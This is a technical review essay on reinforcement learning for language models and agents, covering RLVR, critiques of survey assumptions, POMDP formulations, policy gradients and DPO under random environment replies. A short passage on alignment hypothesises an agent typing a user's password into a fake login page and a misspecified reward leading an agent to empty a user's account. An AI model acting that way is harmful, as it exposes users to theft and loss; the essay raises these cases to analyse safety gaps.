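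*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. RLVR mostly reuses features that the base model already has, so it improves easy problems much more than hard ones. Training on hard problems can extend what the model solves, but the model then forgets how to solve some easy ones. Pass@k can rise on unfamiliar tasks, where the model forgets little, but in heavily trained areas forgetting hides the gain. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the danger to problems that the base model rarely solves, and proposes keeping the policy close to the base model on them.

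Some researchers doubt that these gains reflect new reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a study of arithmetic, concludes that RLVR changes which answers a model gives without reshaping its internal representations of reasoning errors.

On balance, the evidence suggests that short, standard RLVR mainly produces sharpening, with some discovery when training is long or concentrates on hard problems. The evidence is limited because much of it comes from Qwen models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models improved even with random rewards, while Llama and OLMo models often did not. A result from Qwen alone may therefore reflect Qwen's pretraining more than the effects of reinforcement learning.

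Sharpening is still useful. A model that solves a problem in nine attempts out of ten is far more useful than one that needs 100 attempts and a program to pick out the right answer. But for tasks where the base model never succeeds, RLVR, which the surveys usually recommend, needs to be combined with something else, such as distillation or easier practice problems. Yue and colleagues also suggest that RLVR may have found so little that was new because the models in their experiments never interacted with an environment over several turns, and so had no new experience to learn from.

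## Do these surveys assume static, text-only generation?

The most direct criticism of these surveys comes from researchers who study GUI agents. In the related work section of *GUI Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) group together four surveys, which cover RLHF and DPO, reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and multi-agent reinforcement learning. They write that these surveys "address static, text-only generation", which "differs fundamentally from the multimodal ...", where a model has to find the right spot on a screen and operate the interface in real time. Their survey first appeared in April 2026, and the revised version covers work up to August.

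If the surveys do assume static, text-only generation, their advice on matters such as when to prefer DPO may not apply to agents, because researchers developed it for single text responses. If the surveys cover more than that, they may already answer some of the questions about agents.

### Four separate assumptions

The phrase "static, text-only generation" combines four assumptions, and a training setup can drop one of them while keeping the rest.

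- **One response per prompt.** The model answers once and the attempt is over. A model that gets three tries at a maths problem, with its earlier tries added to the prompt, drops this assumption and no other.
- **No outside change.** Between the prompt and the score, only the model's own tokens alter the situation. If a flight sells out while the model is still writing its recommendation, this assumption fails even though the model answers only once.
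- **Text only.** The input and the output are both text. A model that answers questions about photographs drops the assumption for the input alone.
- **A fixed set of prompts.** Developers choose the training prompts in advance, and nothing the model does affects which ones it gets. A program that writes harder maths problems as the model improves drops this assumption, though each problem may still need only one written answer.

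A GUI agent working on a live website violates all four assumptions. To book a train ticket, it produces many outputs, the site responds to each, the input is a series of images, and the pages it sees later depend on what it clicked earlier. A coding agent that fixes a bug through a terminal violates only some of them. It acts over many turns and its commands change the files, but everything it reads and writes is text. Hu and colleagues draw the same contrast between GUI agents and command-line agents, which get their feedback as structured text and exit codes. A survey can therefore be text-only without being static, so the two parts of the claim need to be checked separately.

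### The four cited surveys

The December 2024 survey by Shuhe Wang and colleagues fits the claim well because it covers RLHF, RLAIF and DPO, which in their standard form score or compare complete text responses to a given set of prompts. Hu and colleagues could equally have cited the post-training survey that Wang and colleagues began in July 2024. The training data in its comparison of alignment methods includes conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, summaries of Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with rated responses.

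The second citation is a mistake. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) covers the reverse relationship, in which a language model helps a conventional reinforcement learning agent to learn. It describes four roles for the language model: processing information, designing rewards, making decisions and generating. In one system it mentions, a language model translates people's instructions into a simpler, task-specific language that the agent can follow. Such an agent might control a robot, a car or part of an energy system. It acts, the environment changes, and the agent observes the result, often as an image, so none of the four assumptions applies.

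The third survey is *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). Its first author is Guibin Zhang, not the Kaiyan Zhang who led the survey of reasoning models. It is entirely about interactive agents and draws on more than 500 works. It covers planning, tool use, memory and perception, with applications including web search, coding and GUI navigation. It leaves out reinforcement learning that only raises a model's scores on static benchmarks. It also criticizes earlier work for treating language models as "static conditional generators" that produce a single output. Hu and colleagues therefore cite this survey as an example of the problem even though it had already made much the same criticism.

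A more charitable reading is that Hu and colleagues meant the four citations to support their point about how GUI agents differ, since the citations come right after it at the end of the sentence. They may have, and Guibin Zhang and colleagues do support that point by setting out in detail how agentic training differs from one-response training. But the survey of RLHF, RLAIF and DPO has little to do with interactive agents, so this reading, like the first, doesn't fit all four citations.

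The survey of reasoning models by Kaiyan Zhang and colleagues is the difficult case. Its basic formulas add only the model's own tokens to a prompt from a dataset, so they rely on all four assumptions. On their own, these opening definitions support Hu and colleagues' view.

The later chapters go well beyond those definitions. The survey divides training resources into static collections of problems and dynamic environments, such as games and places to run code. Separate chapters cover agentic tasks, multimodal tasks, systems of several agents, and robotics. Some of the reward methods score each turn of an interaction separately. Of the 27 open models the survey compares, eight take images as well as text, and six of those also take video.

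These topics do get less space than the general theory. Reward design, policy optimisation and sampling fill about 20 of the survey's 64 pages, while the four application chapters take about nine and dynamic environments another three. The survey arguably treats interaction mainly as an application of methods it has already explained for single text responses. This criticism is narrower and better founded than the one Hu and colleagues make.

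### Surveys of images and environments

The same gap between formulas and coverage appears in a survey that is plainly not text-only. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, review more than 200 works on models that interpret images, generate them, or act on what they see. An action in their notation can be a token, a patch of pixels or a step in generating an image. But their definition of the state follows the one for language models:

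$$s_t=(p,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt and $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$ are the model's previous actions. Suppose a GUI agent types a destination on a train website and clicks "Search". The state now contains the prompt, the typing and the click. The agent needs the list of trains that appears to choose its next click, but the state doesn't contain that list, because the website produced it and the formula includes only the prompt and the model's actions.

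Wu and colleagues later describe many systems that the formula doesn't fit. These include robots that navigate buildings and handle objects, and agents for desktop, web and mobile interfaces, some of which train through live interaction over several turns. The formula comes from a background section on reinforcement learning for language models, where a reward model stands in for what they call "the unknown environment". It describes image generation well enough, because a partly generated image depends only on the prompt and the steps already taken.

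*Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) makes a smaller change to the language-model formula, adding only an image to the prompt. The output is still text, and the image stays the same throughout the response. This fits most of the work the survey reviews, such as training a model to describe only what is in a picture, but not all of it. Two of the five reinforcement learning studies it compares involve control tasks, and one of those trains a model on blackjack, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. When the model asks for another card, the card comes from the dealer. The formula can't represent this because its rule for what comes next only adds the model's own tokens.

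The GUI literature was already using a different formula. Li and Huang (2025), in *A Survey on GUI Agents with Foundation Models Enhanced by Reinforcement Learning*, define the state as a capture of the screen and the actions as clicks, typing and similar operations. Transitions between screens are probabilistic, so the same click can have different effects. This survey came out a year before the one by Hu and colleagues, who don't cite it and describe theirs as the first survey devoted exclusively to reinforcement learning for GUI agents. That description may still be accurate, because Li and Huang also cover agents built by prompting and by SFT.

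Li and Huang also distinguish static datasets from dynamic environments, and a GUI agent can work with either. In a static dataset, the screens are recorded in advance and the agent's actions don't change them. In a real environment, the agent may meet an unexpected pop-up advertisement. Hu and colleagues similarly divide training methods into offline, online and hybrid. Offline training uses data collected in advance, so a GUI agent trained only this way has learned from images without seeing the results of its own clicks.

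Of these surveys, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) discusses the assumption of fixed prompts in the most detail. It argues that a fixed dataset has a fixed difficulty, while the model's ability changes as it trains. If the material is too hard, training may become unstable, and if it is too easy, further training stops helping. An environment can instead adjust its tasks to the model's current level. The survey classifies environments by eight attributes, including whether the agent sees the full state, whether the outcome of an action is random, and whether the environment works in text or other media. It also sorts environments into eight groups, including GUIs, coding, games and robotics.

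The claim that surveys assume text-only generation has some support from outside reinforcement learning. In *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026) say that most surveys of agents discuss only systems built on language models, and that others treat images and sound as a side issue. They are describing surveys of how agents work, whatever the training method, so their criticism doesn't show that the surveys cited for the claim assume text-only generation.

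### Comparing formulas with coverage

The table shows which of the four assumptions each reinforcement learning survey makes. "Formula only" means that the survey's basic formula makes the assumption, but the survey also discusses at length work that drops it. The first four rows are the surveys that Hu and colleagues cite, and the last is their own.

| Survey | One response per prompt | No outside change | Text only | Fixed set of prompts |
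|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuhe Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Guibin Zhang and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Kaiyan Zhang and colleagues | Formula only | Formula only | Formula only | Formula only |
| Wu and colleagues | Formula only | Formula only | No | Formula only |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mostly | Mostly | Output only | Mostly |
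| Li and Huang | No | No | No | In part |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Hu and colleagues | No | No | No | In part |

The claim is much more accurate about the surveys' formulas than about their coverage. Only one of the four cited surveys keeps to static, text-only generation throughout, but the formulas in three others, including two that Hu and colleagues don't cite, treat an attempt as one continuous output from the model. Readers can use these surveys to find out which agents exist, but anyone who copies the formulas to train an agent will have to work out where the environment's replies belong.

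The difference may be less fundamental than Hu and colleagues say. They report that the main algorithms for GUI agents are DPO for offline training and GRPO for online and hybrid training, and both came from work on single text responses. They also argue that GUI tasks share the features that made reinforcement learning succeed in board games, alignment and mathematical reasoning, such as sequential decisions and delayed rewards. The wide use of these algorithms shows that developers can get them to work on agents, but the original assumptions could still cause problems, since an algorithm can improve an agent while wasting much of its experience or crediting the wrong actions.

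### Human values in surveys of agents

The surveys of agents also have a gap, because they leave out much of the work on alignment. Guibin Zhang and colleagues exclude "RL for human value alignment", apart from occasional mentions, and give the example of training a model to refuse harmful requests. Hu and colleagues leave out work on aligning language models unless it relates to GUI agents. Both exclusions are reasonable for such a large subject. But the alignment surveys mostly discuss what a model writes, so both groups can miss questions about how an aligned model should act.

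For example, an alignment survey may explain how to train a model to refuse requests for help with phishing emails, while an agent survey may explain how to train one to complete a purchase. Suppose that halfway through a purchase, the agent reaches a fake login page that prompts for the user's password. No one has made a harmful request, and typing the password may look like the quickest way to finish.

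Hu and colleagues discuss such dangers in their chapter on future directions, including phishing, deceptive page layouts and irreversible operations. They also warn that an agent that keeps learning after release could gradually lose its earlier safety training. They propose isolated test environments, permission checks, ways to reverse actions, and ways for people to intervene. They also want developers to build limits on behaviour into the training objective, so that safety doesn't depend on patches added at release. These proposals are sensible, but the discussion doesn't review how well any alignment method performs on agents.

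The survey of environments by Li and colleagues uses "alignment" differently from the RLHF literature. Its "Environment-Agent Alignment" is the goal of maximising the agent's expected reward. If a faulty reward paid an agent for spending as much of the user's money as possible, an agent that emptied the account would be well aligned in this sense but clearly misaligned in the RLHF sense. Readers who search the agent literature for "alignment" need to check which meaning each paper uses.

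Nguyen and colleagues come closest to combining human preferences with input other than text, but most of the behaviour they discuss is written answers about images. None of the surveys in the table is mainly about aligning models that act, although surveys of agent safety may well be.

Developers, however, have combined preference training and training on tasks in a single model, where each can change what the other has taught. Hu and colleagues report that OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, released in January 2025, used both RLHF-style alignment and reinforcement learning on computer tasks whose results a program could check. They describe Anthropic's computer-use model, available since late 2024, as relying on RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against a written list of principles.

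## One response or a sequence of actions

Before training a language model by reinforcement learning, a developer must choose what counts as one decision, such as a whole response, a single token, or a command that an agent sends to a computer. Each choice leads to a different decision process, a formal description of the information available at each decision and what happens next. Most of the surveys' basic formulas describe a process in which only the model acts, so they don't include what a website sends back.

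### Three decision processes

In the simplest process, the model receives a prompt, picks one complete response, and collects a reward. The horizon, the number of decisions in an attempt, is 1. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, and the InstructGPT paper describes its setup in these terms. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, gives the example of a system that chooses which advertisement to show on a web page. The choice affects whether the visitor clicks, but not which page comes next.

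The token-by-token process divides the same response into many decisions. It is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Here the action $a_t$ is the next token, which joins the existing text $s_t$ to form the next state:

$$s_{t+1}=(s_t,a_t)$$

All the randomness in this process comes from the policy, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out.

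These two processes describe the same behaviour at different levels of detail. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole response is their product, 0.36. The token-by-token description matters only if the algorithm gives different tokens different advantages, as PPO does but GRPO doesn't. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) that under GRPO the token-by-token process therefore reduces to a contextual bandit. They show that with right-or-wrong rewards, and ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO amounts to repeated fine-tuning on the model's own answers, toward the correct ones and away from the wrong ones. In their experiments on school-level word problems and the Countdown number puzzle, this kind of fine-tuning did about as well as GRPO.

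A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds an environment with a state of its own. The model sees only part of that state, and its actions can change it. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, define one for an agent that fixes bugs. The hidden state is everything on the computer, including files and running processes. An action is a command, and an observation is whatever the command prints. Because the agent never sees the full state, it decides from the history:

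$$h_t=(o_0,\;a_0,o_1,\;\dots,\;a_{t-1},o_t)$$

Here $o_0$ is the bug report, and each later $o$ is the reply to the previous action. Every action is still a string of tokens, so the token-by-token process continues within each turn. Golubev and colleagues call single-turn tasks a "degenerate case" of this multi-turn process, with no feedback from the environment.

### An agent cancels a hotel booking

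Suppose a user has two hotel bookings on a travel website, one in Lisbon for 3 June and one in Porto for 10 June, and asks an agent to cancel the second. The agent sees screenshots and responds with clicks and typing. It opens the list of bookings and clicks "Cancel" next to Porto. A box appears asking for confirmation, so it clicks "Confirm". It then checks the list again and tells the user that the booking is cancelled.

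Much of the state never appears on the screen, most importantly the website's database, which records whether each booking is active. *ProgAgent* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, divides the state into the environment, such as databases and files, and the history of the interaction. A program reads both at the end and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For the hotel task, the program could check that the Porto booking is cancelled, that the Lisbon booking is still active, and that the agent's final message is true.

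Suppose the site responds to "Confirm" with "Something went wrong". The database may or may not have cancelled the booking before the error occurred. The agent should stop if the booking was cancelled and try again if it wasn't, but the screenshot is the same in both cases. Murphy calls this problem perceptual aliasing. A sensible agent would go back to the list to find out, an action it takes only to get information. In the token-by-token process, such an action would be pointless because the text is the entire state and the model already has all of it.

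### The formal comparison

Guibin Zhang and colleagues set out the differences in their survey of agentic reinforcement learning. They call the older approach "preference-based" fine-tuning, although their definition also covers answers that a program checks. The last column applies their scheme to the hotel task.

| Element | Older training | Agentic training | Hotel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | One prompt, and the attempt ends after the response | A changing state $s_t$, which the agent sees only through observations | The database, the open page and the user's session |
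| Action | Text | Text, or an operation that uses a tool or changes the environment | A click, typing, or a message to the user |
| Transition | Certain: the response ends the attempt | Random: $s_{t+1}\sim P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ | "Confirm" usually cancels the booking but sometimes fails |
| Reward | One score, $r(a)$ | A reward for the task, optional rewards for progress, otherwise zero | 1 if only Porto is cancelled, otherwise 0 |
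| Objective | The average score, $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$ | The average discounted total, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)]$ | A high success rate, preferably in few steps |

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a small incentive to finish quickly.

The comparison makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. The older column describes the process as a single decision and omits the token-by-token description, which already has many steps. Multi-turn training also doesn't require the listed differences in reward and objective. Golubev and colleagues, for example, train a multi-turn agent on a success reward that is zero until the end, and they sum rewards without a discount.

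The scheme needs two corrections for practical use. Guibin Zhang and colleagues treat text as output that leaves the environment unchanged, which is right for private reasoning but not for messages to a user, who is part of the environment. If the agent asks, "Do you mean the Porto booking?", the user's answer depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues also have the agent choose its action from the current observation. If the confirmation box says only "Are you sure?", the agent has to remember which booking it clicked. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) gives the usual rule that a POMDP policy has to depend on the history of observations.

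### Interactive and multimodal are different properties

None of these definitions mentions images. A model is multimodal if it handles images or sound as well as text, and it is interactive if its outputs change an environment that replies. A task can have either property without the other:

| | One response | Many turns with an environment |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A maths answer | A terminal session |
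| Images and text | A question about a chart | A browser seen through screenshots |

A question about a chart fits the older formulas once the image is part of the prompt. The model may make a perceptual error, such as misreading a bar, but the chart doesn't change while the model writes, and the model can't take an action that reveals more of it. A terminal session is all text, but it needs a POMDP because the model can't see most of the computer's state. The hotel task changes from a multimodal interactive task to a text-only one if the agent gets its list of bookings as text from a programming interface instead of a screenshot. In both versions, the agent can't see the database and the cancellation can fail.

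*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the two properties are separate in practice. The paper studies how agents can try a wider range of strategies during training. It uses one POMDP formulation and GRPO for four environments: a phone interface that the agent sees as pixels, a set of software tools, a coding environment, and a simulated home where the agent receives text descriptions of what is nearby. Changing from text to pixels affects what the policy has to recognise, but it doesn't require a different kind of decision process.

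### The case for continuity

Kaiyan Zhang and colleagues write in their survey of reasoning models that the concepts of reinforcement learning map onto language with "minimal adaptation". They are referring to static generation, but there is a good argument for extending the claim to agents, because bandits and MDPs can both be treated as special cases of the POMDP, as Murphy does. An MDP is a POMDP in which the agent sees the whole state, and a contextual bandit is one in which actions have no effect on the next state.

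A POMDP can also become an MDP if the history serves as the state. The update rule then looks familiar:

$$h_{t+1}=(h_t,a_t,o_{t+1})$$

The new state is still the old text plus an addition, but the environment now writes part of that addition. *BOAD* (2025), a paper on software agents, uses this version and calls its process an MDP, while Golubev and colleagues call much the same kind of task a POMDP. Readers can therefore infer little about how hard a paper's tasks are from which name it uses.

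The history is enough to act on because it contains everything the agent could know. In theory, the agent could compress it into a belief, a probability for each possible hidden state, such as a 70% chance that the Porto booking is already cancelled. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) describes how a POMDP becomes a fully observed MDP over these beliefs. Computing exact beliefs usually takes far too much computation, but *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a policy loses nothing by using the complete history instead. Language models already do this when they read a conversation from the beginning. However, the complete history can be long. Golubev and colleagues needed room for 131,000 tokens in their final stage of training, and if an agent has to drop old turns to save space, the 2020 result no longer applies.

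### Why the policy gradient keeps its form

The strongest point for continuity is a short derivation. A trajectory $\tau$ contains both the model's actions and the environment's replies, so its probability is a product of both:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=p(o_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;p_{\mathrm{env}}(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $p_{\mathrm{env}}$ is the probability of each reply. Suppose the agent clicks "Cancel" next to Porto with probability 0.6, the confirmation box appears with probability 0.9, the agent clicks "Confirm" with probability 0.5, and the site accepts with probability 0.8. The probability of the trajectory is the product of these, 0.216. Training can change the 0.6 and the 0.5, but not the other two, which depend on the website.

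Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau)=\log p(o_0)+\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)+\sum_t\log p_{\mathrm{env}}(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The gradient measures how this changes when $\theta$ changes. The first and last terms don't contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero. The average reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$, where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward. Because $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, its gradient is

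$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward gives the advantage version from the static case. The developer doesn't need to know how the website works or what its database contains. The reward can also depend on the hidden database, because $\theta$ doesn't directly influence the database either. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2000, posted online in 2025) already gave a policy-gradient algorithm that requires no knowledge of the underlying state. DPO is derived differently, and random outcomes cause separate problems for it.

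Training software stores a trajectory as one long text in which the model's tokens alternate with the environment's. The model can assign probabilities to the website's words too, so a program could train on them by mistake. After a successful attempt, the update would then make the model more likely to write confirmation notices itself. Developers therefore mask the observation tokens by giving them zero weight in the loss, but keep them in the context so the model can still read them. Golubev and colleagues do this in the imitation stage before reinforcement learning, and they also mask any command with a formatting error. The derivation doesn't require that second mask, but they added it because the untrained model often got the format wrong.

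The environment terms drop out of the gradient only if the environment doesn't depend on the weights being trained. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes designs where one language model plays the agent, the environment and the judge, with a different prompt for each role. If training updated that shared model, the environment's replies would change with $\theta$, and the formula would leave out part of the gradient. Using a frozen copy of the model as the environment avoids this.

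Golubev and colleagues also show that the approach works on a real task, fixing software bugs over many turns. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO developed for single-turn reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, its score rose from 11% to 20% after it learned to imitate its own successful attempts, and to 39% after reinforcement learning.

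### Why the same formula can give worse estimates

The formula averages over all possible trajectories, but training has to estimate that average from a few. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to actions, argues that hidden state, unpredictable replies and long trajectories make the estimation much harder for agents. The estimates can be correct on average but still too noisy to use.

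Randomness is the easiest to see. In eight attempts at the hotel task, the agent might find the bookings through the menu four times and through the search box four times. It chooses the right booking every time, but the site fails at random in two attempts. The group's average reward is 0.75, so under GRPO each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. If both failures happen on search attempts, the update shifts the agent towards the menu, although the two routes are equally good. Both failures will fall on the same route about 43% of the time. The errors cancel over many groups, but this takes more rollouts. By contrast, with a maths answer and a reliable checker, the same response always gets the same score.

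Hidden state adds noise in a similar way. Suppose a rule that never appears on the screen makes half of all bookings impossible to cancel. An agent that does everything right succeeds half the time, so the best baseline it can compute from the history is 0.5. Its correct actions then get an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, depending on whether the booking can be canceled. If the baseline could use the rule, every advantage would be zero.

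Chenchen Zhang also proves the stronger result that it can be impossible to tell from the text history, the action and the outcome alone whether an action helped or hurt. The proof uses a case where the action always matches a hidden variable. This could happen in recorded data if the people who chose the actions saw more than the recording shows. An agent that chooses actions based on its own recorded history doesn't have that extra information, so the result matters more for old logs than for fresh rollouts.

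The effect of length is harder to judge. In Chenchen Zhang's survey, a competition maths answer takes one turn and 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more, while a task on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, takes 50 to 100 turns and 200,000 to a million tokens. Zhang estimates in one passage that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse with 100 turns than in a single-turn task, but later rejects any universal multiplier because the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the effects of different actions vary together. The later passage is more convincing. Simple shopping and household tasks take 5 to 20 turns but only 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, no more than a hard maths problem, and many of those tokens come from the environment. Long trajectories do create a credit assignment problem, because a single final reward has to cover many different actions.

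Developers reduce the noise partly by choosing their environments. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and discarded tasks with inconsistent results. Together with other filters, this cut their dataset from 21,336 tasks to 7,249. Training settings may also need to change. DAPO's wider clipping range, which had helped with reasoning, was broadly harmful in all four environments Szot and colleagues used. Golubev and colleagues lowered the range's upper limit when they moved to longer trajectories.

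### Is it a paradigm shift?

Guibin Zhang and colleagues call the move from single responses to agents a "paradigm shift". Van Duijn and colleagues write that the standard loop of agent and environment suits agentic language models "quite well". They use "paradigm shift" for the growing role of learning while a model is in use, without changing its weights.

The phrase is too strong for the mathematics. The single response is the unusual case, and RLHF began with agents that acted over many steps. The algorithms have changed less than the tasks. GRPO still gives every token in an agent's trajectory the same advantage, so part of the criticism by Samineni and colleagues applies to agents too. The process now has real intermediate states, but GRPO does not use them to assign credit. Tasks also vary by degree in randomness, hidden state and length. A terminal with fixed files and reliable tests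 may behave almost as predictably as a maths checker, while a live travel site may not.

To explore another ending to a half-written maths solution, a developer only has to give the model the same text again and let it continue. This isn't enough for an agent, because its text history doesn't contain the environment. Once the agent has cancelled the Porto booking, giving the model its earlier history won't bring the booking back. The developer needs a copy of the website that can return to its earlier state, or a good simulation of one, and changing the training formula can't provide either.

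## Preference comparisons and DPO when outcomes depend on luck

When the environment's replies are random, DPO can favor the wrong action even with unlimited data, because its derivation assumes that the model's choices fully determine what happens. The policy gradient doesn't have this problem, because luck only adds noise that averages out over enough rollouts.

### Where the DPO loss comes from

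DPO starts from the RLHF objective, the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

To get the best policy, take the reference policy and multiply each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which favours responses with high rewards. The products no longer add up to 1, so divide them by their sum, $Z(x)$:

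$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging turns this into a formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this back into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

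Suppose an agent chooses between action A, which always gives a reward of 6, and action B, which always gives 7. Let $\beta$ be 1 and let the reference policy choose each half the time. Since $e^6$ is about 403 and $e^7$ about 1,097, the best policy chooses B 73% of the time and A 27%. The log-odds of A, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, are −1, which equals A's reward minus B's.

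The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry reward difference, leaving the DPO loss. In the example, labelers choose A in 27% of comparisons, since $\sigma(6-7) \approx 0.27$. DPO correctly fits log-odds of −1 to those labels.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that rewards written this way can represent all preferences that Bradley-Terry can describe. Adding a suitable term that depends only on the prompt puts any reward function in this form without changing the preferences or the best policy.

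### The same derivation for tokens

The original derivation treats a whole response as one choice. A later paper by some of the same researchers, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeats it for the token-by-token process. This needs two new quantities. The value $V^*(s)$ is the most that a policy can expect to earn from state $s$ onward, after subtracting the KL penalty. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in that state plus the value of the state that follows. The best policy has the same form as before, with $Q^*$ replacing the reward and $V^*$ replacing $\beta\log Z$:

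$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)$$

In static generation, the next state is certain, so $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is $r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$. The log-ratio for one token is therefore the reward plus the change in value, $V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$.

Over a whole response, the changes in value telescope, meaning that every value except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. If the values along a three-token response are 3, 5, 4 and finally 0, the changes are +2, −1 and −4, which add up to −3 whatever the middle values are. This leaves

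$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_0)$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the starting value $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels in a comparison, just as $\beta\log Z$ did. The loss doesn't change, but each token now has its own implicit reward. Wang and colleagues present this in their survey as a way to make DPO's credit assignment explicit.

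The evidence that DPO learns useful token rewards is mostly qualitative. One example in the 2024 paper takes a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changes the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO gave the wrong details low implicit rewards, while the rewards for most other tokens stayed about the same.

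The paper also explains why DPO often makes preferred responses less likely. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference policy's own responses, is $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which starts at zero and falls as the policy moves away from the reference. Developers often make the reference by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so the average falls for those responses in particular.

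Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on full trajectories could teach a web-browsing model how to explore. Their proof assumes that the model's own tokens determine the next state, so it covers this case only if websites respond predictably.

### What random replies leave behind

Suppose a website replies after each action, and the same click can produce different pages. $Q^*$ then contains the average value over all the possible replies, $\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})]$, while the recorded trajectory contains only the page that actually appeared. The values no longer telescope, and the total reward becomes

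$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_0)+\sum_t\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each reply was than the agent could have expected. Two trajectories usually have different luck, so the sum doesn't cancel when a labeler compares them. Computing it requires $V^*$, which we can't get from the two policies' probabilities.

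*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula and concludes that the log-ratio no longer equals the reward. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had already derived the leftover term and shown how it depends on the environment's randomness. With a probability of at least 90%, the term's size is at most four times the square root of the summed variances that the replies add to the value. If each of ten replies shifts the value with a standard deviation of 0.1, this limit is about 1.3. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 13, which is easily enough to outweigh the difference between a good action and a bad one.

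When DPO is applied to whole trajectories, its formula for the best policy assumes that training can make any high-reward trajectory more likely, even by making the website more likely to give favorable replies to the same actions, which no policy can do. The problem is easy to miss because the website's probabilities are the same under the trained policy and the reference, so they cancel in the loss.

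### A gamble against a sure payment

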